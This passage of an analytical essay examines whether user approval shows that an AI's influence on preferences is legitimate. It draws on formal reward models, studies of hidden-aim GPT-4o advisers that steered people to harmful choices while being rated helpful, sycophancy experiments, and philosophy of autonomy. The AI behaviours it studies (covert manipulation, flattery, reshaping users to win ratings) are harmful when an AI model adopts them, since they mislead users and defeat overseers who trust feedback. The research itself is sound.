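| Privileged reward | One cognitive state chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

The letters UD in the last objective stand for unambiguous desirability. Write EU(π; θ) for the total score that a person in state θ would expect to give policy π. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

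EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(π_noop; θ) for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved by one standard without making it worse by another. This allows some influence. For example, suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but they and the present Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may persuade Taylor either way.

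This extends an idea from the debate about nudges, which are small changes in how an institution presents a choice. As Carroll and colleagues report, the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could pass this test, because it might change the preferences people judge by. He suggested that people should agree both before and after the nudge that it is beneficial.

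Pettigrew's condition handles Bob's case, because he would have objected beforehand. ParetoUD is stricter, since it gives a veto to everyone the person could become. If the assistant could turn Alice into someone who resented all advice about food, that possible Alice could block advice the real Alice had asked for.

These toy examples show only that each objective can fail in some case. The cautious objectives work well for Bob and the poet, because a system following them leaves both alone. But they work poorly for services meant to change people, such as tutoring and therapy, where doing nothing helps no one.

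### How far ahead the system looks

Since steering Bob pays only from the third step, it is tempting to stop systems from planning that far. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens as the horizon grows. It applies to cases in which everything is deterministic, the numbers of states and actions are finite, and the person has just two cognitive states, an original θ₀ and an altered θ₁. Only one particular action moves them from θ₀ to θ₁, and they cannot go back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an unlimited future, of following π from world state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state, s₁ the state just after the influencing action, and N the set of policies that never take it. If there is a policy π and a positive number ε such that

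r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε, with the maximum over all π′ in N,

then every optimal policy influences the person once H is large enough. In words, if the altered person would give higher scores on average than the original person ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead will alter them.

The proof rests on the fact that the system pays for the change once and profits from it for ever. After h steps the profit exceeds εh, up to a fixed cost, so it eventually outgrows that cost however large it is. Suppose the nurse's ratings average three out of five while the assistant is frank with her, and four once she has come to rely on its reassurance. If winning her over costs the assistant 20 points in lost ratings, it has recovered them after another 20 conversations. (Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover Bob, who recovers whenever the system leaves him alone, but the reasoning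 is the same.)

The theorem describes the best policy for a given objective, but training may never find that policy. Carroll and colleagues say it is still unknown whether real recommender systems learn harmful long-term strategies.

Shortening the horizon to a single step leads a system to choose clickbait, which wins the next click but loses the user's trust later. A system with a longer horizon may avoid it, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube picked videos one at a time, but it picked them by their predicted effect on the length of the viewer's whole session. If a company keeps retraining such a predictor on its own results, the system will, under idealised assumptions, end up acting as if it had planned the whole session.

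### The same numbers with a different story

Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she rates inaction 10 and a nudge −100. When energised, she rates inaction −100 and a nudge 100. She then thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is too tired to want it.

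Diana's case has the same numbers and structure as Bob's. But many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and the trainer to get Diana off the couch. If they are right, no rule based only on the states, actions, probabilities and scores can give the correct answer in both cases, because a rule that favors the original Bob's preferences also favors the tired Diana's. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure may not be enough to identify which influence is legitimate. They don't claim that the trainer is clearly right, since Diana may have good reason to want some peace.

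One objection is that the model leaves out too much, including whether the conspiracy theories were false and whether Diana had signed up for the trainer and told it to ignore her excuses. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such gaps, but doubt that anyone could fill them all in practice. They also note that people in the model can score what the AI does but can't directly score a change in their own standards. Diana can't say, for instance, that she would like to become keener on exercise but not through guilt.

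The objection seems right that judging whether a change was legitimate requires knowing more about it than a person's scores before and after. Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the phrase "preference laundering" for when a system appears to serve a user's wishes while gradually shaping them towards its own ends. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots, similarly distinguishes manipulation from other influence by whose interests it serves, and holds that evaluators must judge influence against the user's own goals. That works for Bob as long as the evaluator recorded his goals before the system converted him, because afterwards showing him more conspiracy content does serve his goals.

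Sharma and colleagues looked instead at how users came to change their positions. When they classified conversations with Claude, they could still count a change as genuine moral learning, provided that the user had reflected on the AI's view, integrated it thoughtfully and felt that the new view was authentically theirs. This could separate someone who had argued the matter through from someone who had simply absorbed the AI's view. The last condition does little to separate them, however, because a successfully converted Bob would also feel that his views were his own.

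### Why the earlier self should not have a veto

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a reason not to rely on a person's judgment from before the AI arrived, though Bob's case makes it natural to do so. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. Beforehand, people can't know what being a parent will be like for them, and the values they use to decide may not be the ones they have afterwards.

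If an assistant let people's earlier selves veto every change in their values, it would keep them from becoming conspiracy theorists, but also from many of the experiences through which they grow. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use Paul's argument this way in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* to argue against AI systems that anchor people to their current values.

Paul's argument doesn't justify deciding by the later self's values either. A devoted parent is glad to have had the child, but might have been just as glad of a childless life after living it for ten years. Pettigrew proposes choosing by a weighted average of the values of past, present and future selves, but the weights are hard to choose. In Bob's case, replacing inaction with conspiracy content scores 110 lower per step by the original Bob's values and 200 higher by the converted Bob's. The average therefore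 favors steering once the converted Bob has more than 110/310 of the weight, or about 35%. Most of us would want to know how he came to be converted before giving him that much.

The later self's answer also depends on when one asks. In an experiment reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation of at most ten minutes with a language model shifted people's stated value priorities towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the rating scale, compared with a control group. This small to medium effect had faded by the next task, so anyone who asked for participants' final preferences straight after the conversation would have recorded priorities they held only briefly. Other changes last longer. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short dialogues with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that persisted for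 at least two months.

### Governing how preferences develop

Recent formal work has mostly stopped looking for the one self whose preferences should count, and studies how preferences develop over time. Tomašev and colleagues model a population in which every user has a personal assistant. A user's values at step t are V(t), and the assistant's picture of those values is M(t). The assistant updates its picture by

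M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

and its influence moves the user's values by α(M(t) − V(t)). Here λ is how quickly the assistant learns, and α is how strongly it draws the user towards its picture of them. Because M is built up from past values, the user is drawn towards the person they used to be.

Suppose the nurse has come to care more about being home in the evenings. An assistant whose model of her is a year old may keep recommending the ward's night shifts and gradually draw her back to her old priorities. It may be serving her old values faithfully, and it isn't flattering her or chasing ratings. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a fixed α can leave people with values that no longer suit their circumstances, and favour systems that adapt.

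They also assume that people use an assistant more the more accurate its picture of their values is. This allows what they call trust traps, in which a user and an assistant agree and the user keeps relying on it, while both lose touch with the world. If real users behave like this, continued use is evidence that the assistant matches them, but not that it is good for them. The simulations don't test this assumption about use on real people.

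A more serious limitation is that the model measures people's success by how well their values fit their environment. Tomašev and colleagues say that this is not an ethical claim, and that resisting one's society is sometimes a moral necessity. The caveat matters because, by the model's measure, a villager who has stopped wanting clean water does better in a village without any. The model can show how an assistant might trap people in old values, but it can't show whether the values that suit their new circumstances would be better.

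Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, are more willing to say what good development looks like. They treat influence on preferences as unavoidable and aim to keep it within limits. They divide preferences into four layers (short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and values) and model people's beliefs separately. They also distinguish what the AI does from how its designers set up the interaction. In version B, the soothing replies are the AI's behavior, and the developer's decision to ask for ratings is part of the setup.

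A system may then pursue its best estimate of the person's wellbeing, subject to five constraints. It should not set the layers of their preferences against each other. The person should not be dissatisfied at the end with how things went. Their preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline policy. The factual beliefs behind their preferences should not become less accurate. The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

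The second constraint, which Kanwal and Tran call reflective endorsement, evaluates the whole history by the person's final preferences. Once converted, Bob has no complaints, so his conversion passes, as it did under final reward. The constraint on factual beliefs can separate Bob's case from Diana's because it uses information that the original model left out. If the conspiracy theories are false, it rules out showing them to Bob, while a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana about anything.

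The nurse's case is harder. Her patients may well need her, and "things will look better in a month" is hardly a claim anyone could have checked at the time. The limit on the speed of change could even favour the wrong assistant, because hearing about the pension in version A might have changed her mind in an afternoon, whereas version B took a year. A limit on the total change might rule out version B, but that depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline or the size of the limits, though they suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for an educational system. They acknowledge that once preferences can change, we cannot say what alignment requires without deciding which changes count as improvements.

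### Can agreed norms settle the matter?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to stop treating preferences as the target. They allow that an assistant can often serve what a person would want if better informed, which accounts for changes that come from learning. But people's values also change without their becoming better informed, for instance when they adapt to an oppressive environment or take up a new way of life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that weighting a person's successive selves would solve this, partly because it treats someone as a series of moments and ignores the practical unity of a life.

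Their alternative is to align an AI system with standards appropriate to its role, such as that of a good assistant, which everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on. We hold doctors and teachers to similar standards. A good teacher changes what pupils care about, and we judge the teacher partly by professional standards that don't depend on whether the pupils are pleased.

A hospital might adopt a norm that the nurse's assistant must not adjust its advice to raise its ratings. The hospital could enforce this without first working out which of the nurse's preferences are really hers. The norm would also apply from the start, before there is a grateful user to point to.

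But agreeing to a norm is itself a kind of approval, so we can ask how people came to agree. Nurses whom an assistant has soothed for a year may well vote for a norm that permits soothing. Carroll and colleagues note that their model could easily extend to a group, with the changing reward function representing the group's combined preferences. If AI systems can shift what a society thinks an assistant may do, a later consensus in favour of those systems is not independent of them, just as Bob's verdict is not independent of the conspiracy content.

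Agreement still has some advantages over one person's rating. The parties can include people the system has not influenced, and people who would lose by the norm and so have a reason to find fault with it. They also have to give each other reasons, which outsiders can examine. The doubt remains, but people can investigate it. The hospital could ask both nurses who have never used the assistant and nurses who have used it for a year whether it should be allowed to reassure people to improve its ratings. If both groups say yes, the assistant's influence is unlikely to be the explanation. If only the long-term users do, the hospital would need to find out whether they have learned something about the assistant or have been won over by it.

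## What ratings and feelings of ownership show

A hospital that surveys its nurses has to work out afterwards how the assistant influenced them. In an experiment, researchers can choose what an adviser will push for, then ask people what they thought of it and compare their approval with the known influence. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did this or something close to it, and in most of them approval was a poor guide to the influence.

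### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three decisions each. Some people chose what to buy, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one best and three harmful in some way. Among the purchases, for instance, one harmful product was available only by pre-order and had few or no reviews, another exceeded the buyer's budget, and another was cheap at first but needed a subscription. People rated the options on a ten-point scale, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

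All the advisers ran on GPT-4o, with different instructions. The neutral adviser was told to serve the user. A second had a hidden aim, defined by a score that gave 100 points for getting the user to favour one particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option, and nothing for the best one. A third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and false urgency.

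| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: called the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Emotional: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotional: called the adviser helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |

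(Moves to a harmful option include moves from one harmful option to another.)

The neutral adviser changed people's minds almost as often as the others did. Counting moves in both directions, people changed 60% of their purchase decisions after talking to the neutral adviser and 67% after talking to the one with a hidden aim. The gap was wider for emotional decisions, at 41% and 54%. The main difference was where people ended up, so someone who measured only how much each adviser influenced people might have concluded that the two were much alike.

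Many of the people who were satisfied with the adviser with a hidden aim had been swayed by it. It advised 38 people on purchases, and 70 of their 114 decisions moved to a harmful option. Only five of the 38 did not call the adviser helpful. Each person made three decisions, so even if all 15 decisions by those five moved to a harmful option, at least 55 of the 70 harmful moves came from people who said the adviser had helped them.

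The researchers themselves sorted participants' open-ended answers into "helpful" and "not helpful". Participants also rated the advisers on ten-point scales for how personalised, sound and informative they were, and the scores were close. In the emotional scenarios, the adviser with a hidden aim scored slightly higher than the neutral one on all three, though with so few people this may be chance.

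Some people became suspicious even though nobody had asked them about hidden motives. In the purchase scenarios, 13% of those with the hidden-aim adviser mentioned signs of a hidden motive, as did 29% of those whose adviser also had tactics, and nobody in the neutral group. In the emotional scenarios the figures were 8%, 10% and 3%, and these differences could be due to chance. The tactics didn't reliably make the adviser more effective, and they may have made its hidden aim easier to spot.

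The adviser with tactics rarely invented facts. Sabour and colleagues classified about 4% of its replies on purchases as fabrication. It far more often linked the harmful option to pleasant feelings or drew attention away from its drawbacks. Someone checking its replies for false statements would have missed most of its attempts to influence people.

The experiment has limits. The decisions were hypothetical, so nobody lost money. Each group had about 40 people, the researchers tested a single model, and they excluded anyone with a physical or mental illness to protect them. The neutral adviser was also an imperfect baseline, since over a quarter of the purchase decisions made with it moved to a harmful option.

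The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a later version of the study in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), advisers with a hidden aim in that version raised the odds of preferring an inferior option by a factor of five to eight. The helpfulness figures are the same in both versions.

### What a "helpful" verdict is worth

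Suppose someone asks an adviser about a purchase. The adviser is equally likely to be the neutral one or the one with a hidden aim, and afterwards she calls it helpful. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is neutral are the earlier odds multiplied by how much more often the neutral adviser gets this verdict:

1 × (0.975 / 0.868) ≈ 1.12

Odds of 1.12 to 1 are a probability of about 53%. Before she spoke, it was 50%.

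The same calculation works for the other groups and for people who did not call the adviser helpful.

| Neutral adviser compared with | Chance it is neutral after "helpful" | Chance it is neutral after "not helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim, purchases | 53% | 16% |
| Hidden aim and tactics, purchases | 55% | 11% |
| Hidden aim, emotional | 50% | 49% |
| Hidden aim and tactics, emotional | 54% | 34% |

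For purchases, a complaint appears to be much more informative than praise. But only one of 40 people complained about the neutral adviser and five of 38 about the adviser with a hidden aim, so I would not put much weight on the 16%.

 Even the 53% may be too high, since the difference between 39 out of 40 and 33 out of 38 could easily be chance.

Someone who starts out trusting the adviser may still be right to do so. If 95% of advisers are neutral, her liking this one raises the probability that it is neutral from 95% to about 95.5%. Nearly all of that confidence comes from how common neutral advisers are.

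Many ratings together are stronger evidence than one. If the percentages are accurate and people judge independently, 19 people in a row calling the adviser helpful would raise the chance that it is neutral from 50% to about 90%. A company with millions of ratings could easily distinguish the neutral adviser's 97.5% on purchases from the misaligned one's 86.8%, but it would need to know what a neutral adviser would have scored on the same questions. In the emotional scenarios, the neutral adviser scored 87.2%, almost the same as the misaligned one on purchases, so a company can't tell from a score of 87% alone which kind of adviser it has.

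Repeated ratings from one person add less evidence because they are not independent. If a year of soothing has won the nurse over, her tenth and fiftieth top ratings have the same cause. Azra Bihorac, who writes Nonalgorithmic, similarly argues that when health systems survey clinicians about an AI model, high satisfaction does not establish that the model's advice serves them.

### Agreement and approval

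An adviser can distort someone's judgement without having a hidden aim. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. They compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed what users had done 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side about half the time.

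In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or disapproved. Those whose model took their side were about one point surer, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the model's answers more highly, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some participants in the research described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair".

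Another of the experiments separates approval from influence more cleanly. About 800 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply. Cheng and colleagues told some of them that a person had written it and others that an AI had, although the replies were the same and all came from AI systems. The AI label lowered people's ratings of the reply and their trust in it, but it made no significant difference to how far a sycophantic reply swayed them.

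These experiments lacked a neutral condition. The model either affirmed people or disapproved of them, so the difference in ratings could come from enjoying affirmation, disliking criticism, or both. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as implicit approval. In the imagined conflicts, a crowd of readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong, but it is unclear who was right in the real ones, so some people who discussed their own conflicts may have deserved the model's support.

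In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be gently agreeable, and one to agree with users even at the expense of the facts. The fourth, included for comparison, had no such instructions. All four did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. But when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, the gently agreeable one 45% and the most agreeable one 9%.

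Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On five-point scales, they rated the accurate version lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these. People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, and this rate did not differ significantly between versions.

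Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy raised approval and changed people's judgements, while Naveed and Fain found that extra sycophancy did not raise approval and that no version changed opinions more often than the others. The findings on approval are fairly easy to reconcile, because agreement beyond the usual level may not make people any happier. The ordinary model was already sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test where 50% would be neutral. Naveed and Fain's participants did prefer the sycophantic versions to the accurate one, and that comparison is the closest to the one Cheng and colleagues made.

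The findings on influence are harder to compare, partly because people discussing their own quarrels have more reason to want vindication than people discussing single-use plastics. The measures also differed. Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they felt, while Naveed and Fain, who had only about 50 people per version, counted changes of opinion in any direction. That count can miss effects on how firmly people hold a view. People became less confident in 14% of discussions with the accurate version and 4% of those with the ordinary one, though the evidence for an overall difference between versions was borderline.

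Losing some confidence may be a good result if the view was poorly supported, but people might still rate the assistant lower for it. In a separate study, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Their final emails were about equally good whichever version they used, so the accurate version was no less useful there. It is unclear whether people disliked the accurate version's disagreement or its manner, because the instructions changed both.

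### Potential and actual disempowerment

Experiments are short, and participants usually don't choose the task. Sharma and colleagues instead looked at how people used Claude during one week of December 2025. What they call situational disempowerment can affect a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In one of their examples, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking the economy above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

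Transcripts rarely show what users value or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness, but whether this disempowers the patient depends on what the doctor does. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual only when a conversation contained signs of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

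Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with under 1% of those on software.

The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate over about a year.

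| What the AI may have distorted | Signs of actual distortion in the 1.5 million conversations | Thumbs-up share with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up share with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

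The contrast in the last column is at least partly due to how the researchers identified cases. They often recognised distorted actions and value judgements by the user's regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. They could recognise a distorted belief from what the user did because of it, and most of those users still held the belief. The count leaves out people who acted against their values but never noticed, or never returned to say so, and those people might have given high ratings.

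Users' attachment to Claude is another reason for caution about approval. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of actual distortion were more common when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This is only a correlation, and people in difficulty may be both more attached and easier to mislead. Still, if strong approval indicated that the influence was harmless, we would expect distortion to be less common among these users.

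More than 95% of the Claude models' classifications fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. That standard is fairly lenient, because a model could classify a mild case as moderate and still meet it.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model (also called a reward model) would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that tended to draw out such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to choose among the answers. Giving the model more answers to choose from should have made disempowering replies more common if it favoured them and rarer if it penalised them, but their rate barely changed.

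This result is better than the thumbs-up data suggests. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which may have offset some of what users reward. But relying on this model would not have strongly discouraged a developer's AI from giving disempowering replies either. The prompts were not typical of real use, and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent, so the test can't show how large the effect would be in practice.

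The high ratings may instead reflect a robust desire to defer, a possibility the researchers themselves raise. The transcripts give this some support. Where Claude had the potential to distort value judgements, users almost always asked outright for its moral verdict and rarely pushed back. Someone who asks for a verdict, knows it is Claude's and is glad to have it may endorse deferring to Claude. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as disempowering in itself. Whether willing deference can justify an AI's authority is a separate question.

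But knowingly deferring to an AI can't explain all of the approval. Sabour's participants could not have knowingly deferred to an aim that the adviser hid from them. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me", which suggests they had not wanted to hand over as much as they did. A thumbs-up alone can't distinguish these people from those who wanted Claude to decide.

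### Feeling that a conclusion is one's own

Ratings record what people think of the AI. People can also say whether a conclusion is their own, which seems closer to endorsement. In October 2026, Anthropic published a study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in which 50 analysts worked with an AI agent. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, and the agent argued for it honestly.

The analysts followed the agent's lean 86% of the time, though it had a weaker effect on their final recommendation. About half called the recommendation more their own than the agent's. 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

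Because the coin was independent of the analysts' views, they would have matched the lean about half the time if it had made no difference. With two options, a match rate of 86% implies that analysts were, on average, 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent leaned towards it than when it leaned away (2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72).

Learning what the analysts would have chosen by themselves requires a comparison with analysts who had no AI, which the lean effect doesn't provide. If people working alone split evenly, the agent is influencing a choice that could have gone either way. If nearly all of them choose the same option, an agent that leans the other way is talking people out of the view they would otherwise have held.

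The analysts who claimed the recommendation as their own may have been right. The agent argued honestly, and good arguments also change minds. An analyst who checks an argument, finds it convincing and repeats it has made a judgement, even if she doesn't mention where she heard it, just as people seldom credit a colleague who first pointed something out to them.

She may also have absorbed the argument without checking it and feel just as sure that the conclusion is hers. People are not always reliable about this. In experiments on "choice blindness", some people defend choices they never made. We therefore can't tell from her feeling of ownership whether she checked the argument, just as we can't tell from a "helpful" rating which kind of adviser received it.

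If the coin had landed the other way, she would probably have favoured the other option, and she might have felt that this was her own view too. The agent's developer therefore can't cite her agreement as much evidence that the agent favoured the better option. She may still have good reasons for her choice, since on a question with two defensible answers she could have had good reasons either way.

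The same caution applies to ratings. Nearly everyone who asked the neutral adviser about purchases called it helpful, and many had good reason to, since it had moved almost a third of their decisions to the best option. People also praised the adviser that was working against them, but that doesn't make the praise for the neutral adviser any less sincere or accurate. If the nurse in version A gives her assistant the top mark because it told her about the pension, she may be entirely right, but someone would have to check what the assistant told her and whether she had a fair chance to think it over to establish that.

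## Procedural independence: how the preference was formed

Finding out what the assistant told the nurse is worthwhile only if the history of her preference matters. Harry Frankfurt thought it didn't. One of his examples, as Talbert explains in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (2009), is a drug addict who is happy with his addiction. He would take the drug even if he didn't want to be an addict, but he identifies with the craving and wants to act on it. Another addict with an equally strong craving fights it and loses. Frankfurt regards the willing addict's desire as his own, but thinks the unwilling addict is overpowered by a force outside herself.

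Frankfurt called the willing addict's higher-order desire a second-order volition, and he also required that a person hold it wholeheartedly. The nurse in version B meets both conditions. She wants to stay, she is glad to act on that wish, and after a year of soothing she has no reservations left. Frankfurt would presumably have accepted this result. He wrote of someone who wholeheartedly does what he wants that "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Alfred Mele's *Moral Responsibility*, 2025). Frankfurt was discussing responsibility, and he added that a person's desires must fit reasonably well with the rest of their psychology, which the nurse's do, as far as we know.

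But a hypnotist could implant the second-order volition too, and appealing to a third-order desire raises the same problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt answered that the series can end where a person commits herself without reservation and feels no reason to go on deliberating. That may explain why stopping there isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't help with the nurse's case, because the soothing may be why she stopped deliberating.

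### Ann and Beth

Killmister's *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* retells a case that Mele devised to show what Frankfurt's view omits. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work, works long hours and has no outside interests. Her colleague Beth values a rounded life and limits her hours. The Dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he has someone secretly manipulate Beth's brain. Afterwards, Beth has the same values as Ann, drops her other interests and works just as enthusiastically.

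Ann and Beth are now psychological twins. A theory based only on what is in their heads has to imply the same conclusion about both, yet most people feel that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and that Beth's isn't.

Talbert defends Frankfurt's side, using another version of the story in which the manipulation turns Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then maliciously injures someone, it is reasonable to blame her, because blame is a response to the ill will people show us, and we can recognise ill will without knowing where it came from.

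He may well be right about blame, and his argument suggests that Beth's colleagues should take her new love of philosophy seriously. But it doesn't help justify what the Dean did, even if Beth thanks him for it. She would have thanked him just the same if he had made her devote her life to stamp collecting, so her gratitude is no evidence of whether the change was good. We can leave open whether her new values are really hers and still refuse to count her approval in the Dean's favour.

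Mele's own account, as Killmister sets it out, says that a person does not hold an attitude autonomously if all of the following are true:

- An outside force produced the attitude in a way that bypassed her capacity for reflection and judgement.
- She is practically unable to get rid of it or weaken it.
- She did not arrange this herself. (Odysseus did, when he had his crew keep him on board as they passed the Sirens.)
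- She has never had other attitudes that would lead her to endorse it, apart from any that came about in the same way.

Beth meets all four conditions, but the nurse in version B probably does not. The assistant put its case in words she could have questioned, she could still change her mind, and she may have cared about her patients long before she wrote to it. Mele's more recent condition, which concerns responsibility, is even narrower. It applies when someone's values have for years ruled out even wanting to do a certain thing, and manipulation then changes those values suddenly and radically. A year of soothing is too gradual to meet this condition. Mele offers it as only one way a person can fail to be responsible, so he isn't committed to saying that slower influences are harmless. Still, an auditor who looked only for something like brain surgery would pass version B.

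Mele requires only that a certain kind of history be absent, and this feature of his approach is worth keeping. He is reluctant to require any positive history because of imaginary beings such as Athena, who magically comes into existence with all her beliefs and values and the power to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, Mele sees no reason to deny that her values are her own. The same approach is sensible for ordinary people. The nurse does not have to show that she reasoned her way to everything she wants, which hardly anyone could do.

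### Dworkin's condition

Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about endorsing one's life) kept Frankfurt's idea of identification and added a condition. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, summarises Dworkin's account as two requirements. The first, authenticity, is that a person identifies with her beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection. The second, procedural independence, is that no influence has made this identification "in some way alien to the individual".

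Dworkin's condition restricts how people come to identify with what they want, but not what they may want. He allowed that an autonomous person could be a tyrant or a slave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this procedural independence with substantive independence, which also requires people to be free of constraint by others when they form their desires and plans. Someone who thinks hard and then freely joins a strict religious order could have procedural independence without substantive independence. Dworkin's condition has an advantage for judging AI advice, because an auditor can ask whether the nurse's wish to stay is her own without first deciding whether staying is good for her.

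Vice argues that a person can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still lack autonomy. It is therefore safest to treat procedural independence as something that endorsement requires, without assuming that it is enough. Failing the test then rules out endorsement, by the following argument:

1. Approval of an AI's influence counts as endorsement only if it is the person's own judgement.
2. Approval is not the person's own judgement if she has it because something subverted her reflection.
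3. The nurse approves of the assistant because of the way it influenced her.
4. That influence subverted her reflection.
5. So her approval does not count as endorsement.

Premise 1 follows from what "endorsement" means here. Premise 2 applies Dworkin's condition to approval, and the case of Beth and the Dean supports it. The word "because" makes Premise 3 a causal claim, which researchers can test by changing what the assistant says and seeing whether approval changes. If the pension would have kept the nurse on the ward whatever the assistant said, and she likes the assistant because it found her a good course, then the assistant did soothe her, but the soothing explains neither her choice nor her rating.

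Premise 4 is the hard one because it depends on an account of what it takes to subvert someone's reflection. Philosophers who write about manipulation have offered several such accounts.

### Hidden, bypassing and careless influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's power to decide, coercion restricts their acceptable options, and manipulation covertly subverts their decision by exploiting a weakness. Manipulation need not involve any false belief. In one example, Uber drivers who were about to stop work saw messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" The drivers could read the message, and it may have been true, but they were less likely to notice that the figure was arbitrary and that the message exploited people's well-known preoccupation with goals.

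On other accounts, including Mele's account of Beth, manipulation is a problem because it bypasses a person's capacity to reason. An influence can do this without anyone intending it. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* discusses Plum, who grows up surrounded by radio signals that a machine sends out at random. Nobody designed or controls the machine, but the signals act directly on his senses and give him his character, values and ways of reasoning. If bypassing is the problem, Plum's values are as doubtful as they would be if a scientist had chosen the signals. The case is relevant to AI systems because they may affect their users in ways nobody intended.

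Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, proposes that manipulation is careless influence, in which the manipulator wants a certain effect and doesn't care whether the means of getting it gives the other person good reasons. Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. A parent who says "after all I've done for you", for example, is openly laying a guilt trip. Unnoticed influence isn't always manipulative either, since people often fail to notice things that nobody is hiding from them.

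We can apply the idea of carelessness to a language model without deciding what the model cares about, by asking whether it would have said the same thing if the reasons had been different. In version B, an investigator could tell the assistant that the nurse's ward is about to close, or that the clinic has offered her much better hours. If the assistant still says that things will look better in a month, its reassurance doesn't depend on whether she has reason to be reassured. Klenk allows that a technology can be either a firm's tool for manipulating people or a manipulator itself, so we can also ask whether the developer was careless.

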